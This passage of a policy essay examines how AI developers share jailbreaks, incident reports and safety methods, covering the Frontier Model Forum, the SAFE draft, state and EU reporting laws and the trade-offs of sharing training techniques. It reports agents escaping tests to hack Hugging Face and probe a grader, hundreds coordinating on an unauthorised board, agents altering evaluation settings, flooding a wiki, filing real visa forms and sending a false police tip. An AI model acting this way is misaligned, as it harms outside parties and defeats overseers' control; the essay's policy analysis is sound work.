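- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer systems

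The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope of its information sharing narrow so that the teams working on these risks get the information without a lot of material they can't use. That is probably sensible, since customers of commercial threat feeds also preferred a small, well-chosen selection.

FMF members may use the information they receive for only nine purposes. Five are defensive: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, improving safeguards, finding weaknesses in their own systems and preparing for incidents. The other four are testing models, training them to be safer, writing internal safety policies and doing safety research. FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, mainly controls who may read an item, while the FMF also controls how readers may use it. INPO similarly forbids its members to use its information for commercial advantage.

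Safety research is therefore a permitted use of shared information, but it isn't one of the three kinds of information that the agreement covers. Suppose Microsoft sends the others a collection of jailbreaks, and Meta uses it to develop a training method that makes models much harder to trick. Meta has used the collection properly, but none of the three categories clearly covers sending the method back to Microsoft. The agreement is designed for sharing problems, and companies that find solutions might keep them to themselves.

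The line may be less strict in practice. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says members have shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as jailbreaks, but it has not explained what these protocols are. Instructions for blocking a particular jailbreak would fit the first category because they help explain the weakness, but a general technique for making models honest would not. The update is too vague to show that anyone has shared such a technique.

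The FMF calls the first year's results promising and says shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member companies. It has also used the information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as a question about a virus that could come from either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. It plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members.

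All of this evidence comes from the FMF. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The FMF has since listed the permitted uses, but it has not published the text of the agreement, the number of items shared or any penalty for breaking the rules. Because the indicators in the American threat-sharing service AIS were counted, government auditors could show that one or two contributors supplied most of them. Without similar counts from the FMF, outsiders cannot tell whether one member supplies most of the jailbreaks and another sends nothing.

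### Working together against distillation

The best-documented use of the FMF's channel concerns distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies have been sharing information through the FMF to detect Chinese competitors that distill their models in breach of their terms of service.

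The developers have a clear reason to cooperate here, because together they are more likely to detect copying. Suppose someone who wants to copy American models opens accounts with all three developers, and each has a 20% chance of recognising what the accounts are for. Pooling their suspicions would raise each developer's chance of finding out from 20% to about 49%, because the copier would escape only if all three missed the signs, which happens about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that the three chances are independent. A copier who is careful with one company is probably careful with the others, so the gain would be smaller.

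*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use it without restrictions. The argument is sound, but the commercial motive matters for judging the precedent, because every developer that contributes also protects its own business from cheap imitations, a reward it would not get for giving rivals a better safety method. Even in this favourable case, antitrust worries have limited what FMF members discuss, and the FMF's director used the testimony to ask for clearer guidance on distillation.

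### Two government projects

In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and power networks, share information about software flaws found by advanced AI and coordinate their response. A June executive order had directed the Treasury, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director to set it up. Developers of open models are also taking part, although officials did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

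One of the group's aims is to avoid duplicated work, because several people now often find the same flaw on the same day. But the group deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so a developer whose own model had misbehaved would have to report it somewhere else.

The planned AI-ISAC might be that place, at least for security problems. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber director to create it, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said it was still the subject of a "pre-decisional memo" and could not give a launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were trying not to duplicate what companies had already built. The IT-ISAC had objected to the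 plan from the start because of this risk of duplication.

Meserole also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. The FMF runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in this advice, but CISA's problems support it. By May 2026 the agency was short of resources and leadership, and an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described it as "at the table, not in the game". An information-sharing centre needs analysts available to respond, and CISA had trouble keeping contributors to AIS even before these shortages.

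### SAFE, a draft written partly by a victim

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, about two dozen technology companies and other organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. By 4 August it had more than 120 members and was asking for comments on a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The drafters came from organisations including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

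Under the draft, members would report any incident in which an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission or exposed confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and any system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft: "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", even if the agent's operator believed the whole environment was a simulation.

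Members would preserve the agent's instructions, its actions and the permissions it had, and would work to several deadlines.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if there is a credible sign that their data has been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
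| 90 days | Report progress on repairs |

SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Under the draft, it could also publish tests, detection rules and safe configurations, which are small safety methods that anyone could reuse.

The drafters present SAFE as a version of NASA's aviation reporting system (ASRS). NASA never reveals who sent a report, but a SAFE member would normally publish its own account within 30 days, so the confidentiality works more like an embargo in vulnerability disclosure. The draft allows considerable delay, since publication is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

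Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is useful, but flight recorders are used by government investigators after accidents, who can get them whether or not the airline cooperates. ASRS relies on what pilots choose to report. SAFE would seek recordings as detailed as those accident investigators use, but would depend on companies to provide them voluntarily.

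The draft gives companies no safe harbour for the information they share. TinyFish points out in a commentary that regulators and affected parties keep all their legal rights, so a victim's lawyer could demand the records that a member had preserved for SAFE. Like Accascina, TinyFish also criticises the lack of an independent body to hold the data. Victims should be able to obtain the original logs under any scheme, but it is a more serious gap that the draft doesn't protect a company's frank explanation of what its staff did wrong.

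Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of the Open Secure AI Alliance's members, but the companies whose reports would matter most are not members. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists BlackRock, Capital One and Visa as members, and these companies are more likely to be victims of a runaway agent than to train the model behind it. Amazon and Microsoft have contributed software to the alliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the draft guidelines came out, and two of the three had just disclosed attacks by their own models.

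In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Outside researchers who find a flaw can report it through a separate new channel, FLARE-AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI as a remedy for reporting channels that don't share reports with each other.

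### What developers have to report

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident". The law defines this as one of four things:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
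- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

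The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets out the detailed deadlines, which apply to security breaches and serious harm.

Under these laws, developers report information to a government but don't have to warn their competitors, so another developer could have the same problem and learn nothing from the report.

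### Who learned what about the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that should not have been connected to the internet. Other developers therefore learned of both failures from public announcements that no American law had required.

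OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a British and American research organisation. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

California's officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, which is understandable given the law's definition. The attack injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, did not come near $1 billion in damage. Whether it met the law's deception criterion is more debatable, because the agents had evaded controls that OpenAI relied on, but someone would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The threshold works for disasters but can exclude incidents that only show how one might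 happen.

The most useful information came from a voluntary investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

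That finding changes what other developers should do. If agents only try to get the answers to a test, a developer can store the answers more securely. If they try to learn how the grader works, the developer also has to protect the grader and should check whether its training has made the agents pursue high scores too strongly. The number of agents also matters, because a monitor that watches each agent separately could miss a plan shared by hundreds of them.

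METR could examine only what its agreement with OpenAI covered. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of such incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. Some facts also came out slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a separate incident on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. Because the incident had no victim outside the company, nobody else could have reported it.

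On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state had earlier found that its AI law did not require the attack to be reported. Whatever the merits of the case, lawyers at other developers will remember it the next time an engineer wants to publish a frank account of a failure. California would have given up little by promising not to use OpenAI's candid disclosures in court, though it would be unreasonable for candor to protect the company from all liability.

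### The wiki that fitted no category

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers had to reconstruct deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

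Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not tell Fortune and other outlets when. If the report arrived before the researchers published, a regulator knew about the incident before any other developer did.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the wiki even to Brussels. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages is not obviously a security breach or a serious harm. SAFE might not have covered it either, because its draft applies to access without permission, and a wiki that anyone can edit arguably gives that permission. But other developers would want to know that agents had found a place to write to each other on the open internet.

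OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's or users' intentions) and promised a framework within weeks. A company can write such a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the framework can cover events that no official category anticipates. But OpenAI would decide which of its own failures to disclose, and it had recently withheld one. The framework would be more convincing if someone outside the company could check the incidents OpenAI left out.

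Anthropic disclosed some odd events of its own in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

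Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help a developer notice what its agents are doing. A rule requiring a report within four or 15 days of discovery would therefore have made little difference to the police, who waited more than two months in all.

The federal government reacted within days. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although Fortune had reported a month earlier that no American law required this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for developers. These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. An incident can qualify even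 if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent.

The Hugging Face attack would count under this definition, and so would the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. The practices also cover near misses, call for logs that nobody can secretly alter, and set up channels for notifying the three agencies. Hoefer expects a collection of such reports to show insurers which precautions reduce risk. If so, it might eventually help create an insurer for AI like the kind nuclear operators have, which charges careless companies more. But the practices are voluntary, and a report detailed enough for that purpose would also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

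### What the schemes have borrowed

Each of these arrangements resembles one or two of the older systems more than the others.

| Arrangement | From ISACs | From vulnerability disclosure | From aviation reporting | From INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Closed membership and confidential exchange | Notice to developers that a published jailbreak may affect | No known immunity | Limits on how members use information, but no known inspections or penalties |
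| SAFE (draft) | Analysis of members' reports | Deadlines for warning, publication and repair | Confidential first reports and near misses, without immunity | Recommendations from past failures, without inspections |
| White House group | Exchange between companies and with officials | Coordinated repair of software flaws | None announced | None announced |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | The basic model | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
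| State and EU laws | None | Deadlines, though for telling a government | Little, because reporting is compulsory | Penalties, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The voluntary schemes have mostly adopted the parts of these precedents that developers and other companies can set up among themselves. The FMF could write a confidentiality agreement on its own, but only a legislature could give its members immunity from lawsuits. The six members could also agree to inspections without outside approval, but they have not announced anything like INPO's visits, and no insurer or regulator is pressing them to accept any.

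The FMF also has no published equivalent of the trust tiers that cybersecurity groups use. With six members this may not matter, since a sender can decide what to send. It will matter more if the FMF admits other developers and governments, as it plans to. A company may be willing to describe a jailbreak to Amazon but not to a start-up with weak security or to an intelligence agency.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

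GovAI's brief would add several of the missing parts by law. It recommends that governments should:

1. require reports of near misses as well as incidents
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
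7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the rest of the industry learns the lessons

The second recommendation follows from the summer's events, since the worst incidents happened during tests. The third would give the AI industry something like aviation's accident investigators, who don't need an invitation to investigate. The fourth would have helped with the wiki, where outsiders had to reconstruct what had happened from the edit history. The last resembles INPO's practice of returning to a plant to check whether the operator has followed its instructions, and it is the only one of the seven that would reliably get information to other developers.

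The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants reports of near misses to stay voluntary, as they usually are in the industries that Wei and Heim compared, while GovAI argues for making them compulsory. A developer whose agent nearly escaped from an internal test has less reason than a pilot to report it, because no outsider saw it happen. GovAI's case is therefore stronger for AI than it would be for aviation, provided that investigators can read the preserved logs. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could hide its near misses.

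A duty to report near misses would also need a sensible threshold. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and its safeguards block a forbidden action in one task out of 10,000. If every blocked action counted as a near miss, the developer would have to file 100 reports a day, and an inspector would learn mostly that the safeguards were working. The federal practices are a better starting point because they count only events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

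Another difficulty is that agents act across national borders. American agents filled a German wiki, and the authority that confirmed having a report about it was in Brussels. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes incident response among its international research priorities. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident and who may see a foreign company's report. California and the EU have already differed on whether they needed to be told about Hugging Face.

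## Sharing a safety method instead of a failure

AI developers' information-sharing schemes deal almost entirely with things that go wrong. Even the agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not clearly cover safety methods. Methods are also harder to share in confidence because they can stay useful for years, including to people who would misuse them.

### Four questions about three items

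A developer might consider giving its competitors a jailbreak, a tool for reading a model's internal states (such as the activation oracle), or a technique for training a model to follow written principles (such as Constitutional AI). Each of the older systems relies on a condition that some of these items don't meet. An embargo works if a fix ends the danger. INPO can enforce its rules because its visitors see how a plant operates. NASA can protect pilots because a report without names rarely reveals who wrote it. A trust tier works if the group can withdraw something that a member still needs.

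| | Jailbreak | Tool for reading internal states | Training on written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fix end the danger? (embargo) | Mostly, if developers host their own models | There is nothing to fix | No, and improvements add to it |
| Can members check how others use it? (enforcement) | Partly | Hardly at all | They can test the resulting model but not trace the method |
| Does it reveal its source? (anonymity) | Usually not | Often | Nearly always |
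| Can the group make a recipient give it up? (tiers) | No, but this rarely matters after a fix | The software, but not the idea | No |

Once developers have blocked a jailbreak on the models they host, a later leak does little harm. A leak of a general defence against jailbreaks could do more. Ball and Hackemann describe an argument that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", because people whose government decides what a chatbot may say can use them to get an answer anyway, much as they use VPNs to reach blocked websites. If a censor got hold of a general defence, people would lose that option. This is a reason to share individual jailbreaks more readily than the best general defences.

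A tool for reading a model's internal states has no fault to repair, so there is no obvious date to end secrecy about it. The main worry about publishing such a tool is that people who understand models better can build stronger ones. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, cite a team that found a way for models to handle longer texts and said the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. They doubt that such unintended advances matter much overall, since so many other people are trying to make models more capable on purpose.

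Improving the method of training models on written principles makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands. Crude attempts to steer a model tend to fail in public. Grok praised Hitler after its owners told it to be more "politically incorrect", according to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite. A propagandist with a more precise method would avoid such public failures, and people would lose the warning they provide.

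Enforcement is difficult for all three. A developer can try a jailbreak on a competitor's public model a month later and see whether it still works, but it can't tell whether the competitor's staff passed the jailbreak on. Researchers use an interpretability tool inside the company, so it may leave no trace in the finished product. If a member used the tool to design a stronger model, the result would look like ordinary progress.

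Members could ask each other's models about Taiwan or an election and notice a slanted answer, but they couldn't tell whether the slant came from a shared training method, an older one or a hidden instruction. Members would also have to agree on what counts as misuse. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. Few companies would let their rivals judge them by the second test.

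Anonymity works best for jailbreaks, because a report of a jailbreak that works on six companies' models could have come from any of them or from an outsider. A useful account of an interpretability tool normally includes results on a particular model, whose size and design may identify its maker. A company's written principles are even more distinctive, and the company has often publicized its approach already. Unlike pilots who report flying at the wrong altitude, the inventors of a method may also want to be named.

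Expulsion hurts a member because it keeps the old jailbreak but gets no warning of the next one. If the group has shared a tool, it can also take back the code or switch off a shared server. That may be less useful than it sounds, because an oracle trained on one company's model can't simply be plugged into another's, so the useful thing to share is the recipe. The recipe for Constitutional AI fits in a paragraph, and a member who has understood it will still know it after being expelled.

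### Separating safety from capability and control

A group could avoid much of this by sharing only research that makes models safer without making them more capable or more obedient to a bad owner. Little research would meet that condition, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an example of a method that would not. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers have used RLHF to make models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

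Guest and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible, and then again to make it less harmful. A tester with access to the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and named some. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it used the same technique in both rounds and changed only the behaviour it rewarded.

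Researchers still argue about whether RLHF sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop it at OpenAI, defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He guesses that his work on RLHF and his early work on training language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argues that companies could have got similar results by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have tried RLHF sooner or later. He also argues that safety researchers needed to build the basic method before they could study how it fails.

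A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient chat service, and that the public would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway.

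Nobody can test what would have happened otherwise. But the commenter's point about other companies complicates the case for secrecy as well as Christiano's argument, because OpenAI had published the method. If competitors ignored it for that long, hiding it would have delayed them less than one might think.

Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors, is even harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge who could not have answered it alone. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. "AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed the technique as a safety method and also showed that it could make a system classify images more accurately. This is to be expected, because a company that can recognise good answers its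 own staff could not have produced can train a model to give more of them. A censor could use the same technique to supervise a model on subjects that its officials don't understand.

The line between safety and capabilities work is also blurred because capabilities work can help safety. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) argues that ordinary capabilities work makes models more useful for safety research, and gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which is much more helpful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was.

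*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* suggests comparing how much a technique speeds up AI with how much it improves the chance of a good outcome, instead of asking whether it is really a safety technique. Guest and colleagues think the ratio is favourable for methods that detect unusual behaviour or discourage models from seeking power. It is probably also favourable for "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. Some of the paper's reviewers disagreed with its examples, so a committee of competitors would presumably disagree more.

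The ratio also depends on who receives an idea and what they choose to do with it, as *Safety isn't safety without a social model* points out. A university that can't afford to train a large model can do little with an insight into capabilities, but a frontier developer can use it the same week. To keep such insights from people who would build stronger models, a group would therefore have to exclude the FMF's members, even though they are the obvious candidates for a group meant to make frontier models safer.

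### Soares's network and earlier proposals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, has proposed a group of this kind. He supports interpretability research but does not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He argues that researchers whose understanding could significantly advance capabilities should keep it within a network spanning several organisations. Members would share freely with each other and commit not to use what they know to advance capabilities.

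Soares wanted interpretability research to go private when it began to succeed, but not immediately. Soares thought the field was not yet near any dangerous insight and that closing it would hinder its growth. Soares also considered it much more urgent to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities. The plan assumes that researchers can recognise when interpretability is beginning to succeed before they publish the results that show it.

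The network would depend on personal promises that nobody could check. Many of the best interpretability researchers work for frontier developers, whose business is to advance capabilities. An engineer can promise not to use an insight but can't easily keep it from a colleague on another team, and the employer may own it.

An independent researcher, porby (2022), had already worked out a more practical design in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. It was meant for people such as a newcomer with nobody to tell who stumbles on a safety technique that also makes training much faster, or an employee whose company won't release a useful result because it might hint at future products. Anyone could submit material to a central hub, but reading it would require approval, and only a handful of people could read the most sensitive items. Contracts would bind readers, and their permissions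 would also depend on their employer, so that a company's work didn't go straight to its competitors.

Porby then consulted about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had. Porby came to expect that staff at large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish anyway. Somebody with wide access would also have to read every submission and tell researchers when they were duplicating each other's work, and there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for that job. The hub would have had to pay trusted experts to coordinate research instead of doing it.

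This survey was small and informal, and the field has grown a lot since 2022. A commenter suggested a simpler version, a single shared workspace without elaborate permissions, and was sure people would use it. But porby found the same difficulty that weakened the government's AIS service, where many organisations were willing to join but few were willing to contribute.

### What rivals could share

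Governments that distrust each other have sometimes shared safety technology. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They judge cooperation to be relatively safe in two areas. One is research on verifying claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The other is agreeing on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident.

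Shared infrastructure and evaluation methods are harder to share safely. A computing centre built for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluators need techniques that draw out everything a model can do, and those techniques also improve its performance. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

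On this view, it is a bad idea to give a hostile government a jailbreak before it is fixed, even though a jailbreak is the easiest of the three items to share among companies that all want it fixed. An interpretability tool might be easier to share if it helped each side verify the other's claims about its models. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess training methods as an area for cooperation.

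The closest precedent for sharing a safety method may be the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

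A permissive action link is rather like a steerability method for a bomb, because it keeps the weapon under its owner's control, whoever the owner is. The US government apparently preferred Soviet weapons under firm Soviet control to weapons that might go off without orders. The same reasoning would favour giving a Chinese developer a method for controlling its agents, if the main fear is that they will escape control. But it doesn't address censorship, because firmer control of a chatbot would give the Chinese government more power over what its citizens read, whereas firmer control of warheads gave the Soviet government no such power.

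In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes tiers for what the British and American AI safety institutes share with a wider network of institutes. They would share testing standards and software by default, normally withhold unreleased models and companies' secrets, and decide case by case on preliminary safety research. Thurnherr is more relaxed about sharing testing software than Bucknall and colleagues are about infrastructure, partly because the network consists mostly of friendlier governments. Neither framework includes censorship by a recipient as a separate risk, so a steerability method could pass both tests and still be unsuitable to share.

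### When is a delay worth having?

A simple model helps to show what restriction can achieve. It is only an illustration. Suppose that outsiders will obtain a method after d years whatever the group does. Each year of secrecy avoids harm worth h but costs excluded good users a benefit worth b, and running the group costs c in total. Compared with immediate publication, restriction gains

d(h − b) − c.

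The table uses invented numbers for two methods, with c set at $10 million. With the first method, censors would do $50 million of harm a year and good users outside the group would gain $30 million. With the second, which careless developers badly need, the harm would be $30 million a year and the gain $50 million.

| Time until outsiders obtain the method | Gain from restricting the first method | Gain from restricting the second method |
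|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$5 million | −$15 million |
| 6 months | 0 | −$20 million |
| 3 years | $50 million | −$70 million |

Restricting the first method breaks even when the delay, d, equals c/(h − b), which is half a year. A shorter delay is worse than none, because it achieves too little to justify the effort of setting up the group. For the second method, any delay is worse than none, and longer delays are worse than shorter ones.

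The sign can easily change. Suppose withholding the first method raises the chance of a $10 billion accident at some outside company by one percentage point a year. That adds $100 million to b, which is enough to remove the case for secrecy, but a group that considered only censors would overlook this risk.

Secrets may not last as long as planned, either. If a leak or independent rediscovery has a 50% chance of ending the secret each year, a planned three-year restriction lasts about 1.3 years on average, and the gain on the first method falls from $50 million to about $15 million. At 90% a year, the restriction lasts about five months on average and does slightly more harm than good. Nobody has measured these rates for safety methods. AI has made rediscovery of software flaws far more common, and models that help with alignment experiments should have a similar effect on safety methods,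 though software flaws are a poor guide to the exact figure.

d should also include only the extra delay that secrecy causes. Companies were slow to adopt RLHF, and a censor could be similarly slow to adopt a published method. If the censor would take two years to adopt a published method and three years to obtain a secret one, d is one year.

The model assumes that the harm only starts later, which is what happens if a group restricts a method and does nothing else. A delay is worth more if people use the time. For example, they could build the censorship benchmarks that Ball and Hackemann call for, which would work without the help of a model's maker. If these benchmarks were ready before a powerful steerability method spread, a censor's work would be easier to expose.

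### The case against closed circles

Even if a group can keep its method secret, its research may be worse, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a method they have never seen. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with people who build safeguards, but they concede that, for this reason, doing so will often be the wrong approach.

One reply is that outsiders don't check much of the published work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie coded the papers alone, but the statistical upper limit on the share of papers citing such a check was 28%. Secrecy would therefore reduce scrutiny less than the ideal of open science suggests, but it would also prevent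 outside checking from improving.

Another reply is that competitors make good critics, because they have the expertise and would be pleased to find flaws in each other's work. But people in a small group tend to share assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff often know each other socially, and reports complaints from academic language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Thurnherr adds that some duplication is healthy in a young field. If six developers adopt the same method from the same document, they also adopt any undiscovered weaknesses it has.

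Supporters of closed groups can argue that publishing takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and that even fast conferences take about three months to publish. This is a good argument against waiting for a journal, but researchers can avoid most of that delay by posting papers online, as most of the field already does.

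Even invited academics would have trouble joining a closed group, because their careers depend on publishing. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, sees a wider move towards a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. One example is an Anthropic policy that could worsen a model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew it after criticism. Konwinski wants a public research commons with enough computing power for academics to work at the frontier without joining a company.

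Konwinski accepts that the dangers of AI are real and does not call for openness regardless of the risk. The essay is mostly about access to models and computing power, which publishing every safety method would not give a university. But a closed group would add to universities' disadvantage. It would also hurt smaller developers, which may need the methods most. The members could license their methods to any company that met a security standard. This would be fairer, though the established companies would write the standard.

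The worry about entrenched leaders is strongest for steerability methods. A government or army that relies on a model needs to know whether the developer trained it to favour the developer's own interests. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a member of METR's staff, argues that such secret loyalties would be much harder to insert if outsiders could see all of a company's research. The writer accepts that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. It would also give every censor access to every method, a risk the essay does not discuss. But if methods were shared only within a closed group, the companies best able to build in a hidden loyalty would be the only ones who knew how the technique worked.

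Some supporters reply that secrecy helps researchers think. Soares's institute stopped publishing by default in 2018, and a commenter on porby's proposal quotes Soares's reason, that "researchers shouldn't have walls inside their minds". People who know their notes will stay private can follow an idea without first asking whether it is safe to publish. That is a real benefit, but a private notebook or a single laboratory provides it just as well as a group of competitors.

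### Between open and closed

A developer can publish what a method achieved without explaining how to reproduce it. This suits training on written principles. A company could publish the principles and the test results, since users need to know what the principles are and how closely the model follows them. It could restrict the training recipe, which a censor would want in order to train a model on its own principles.

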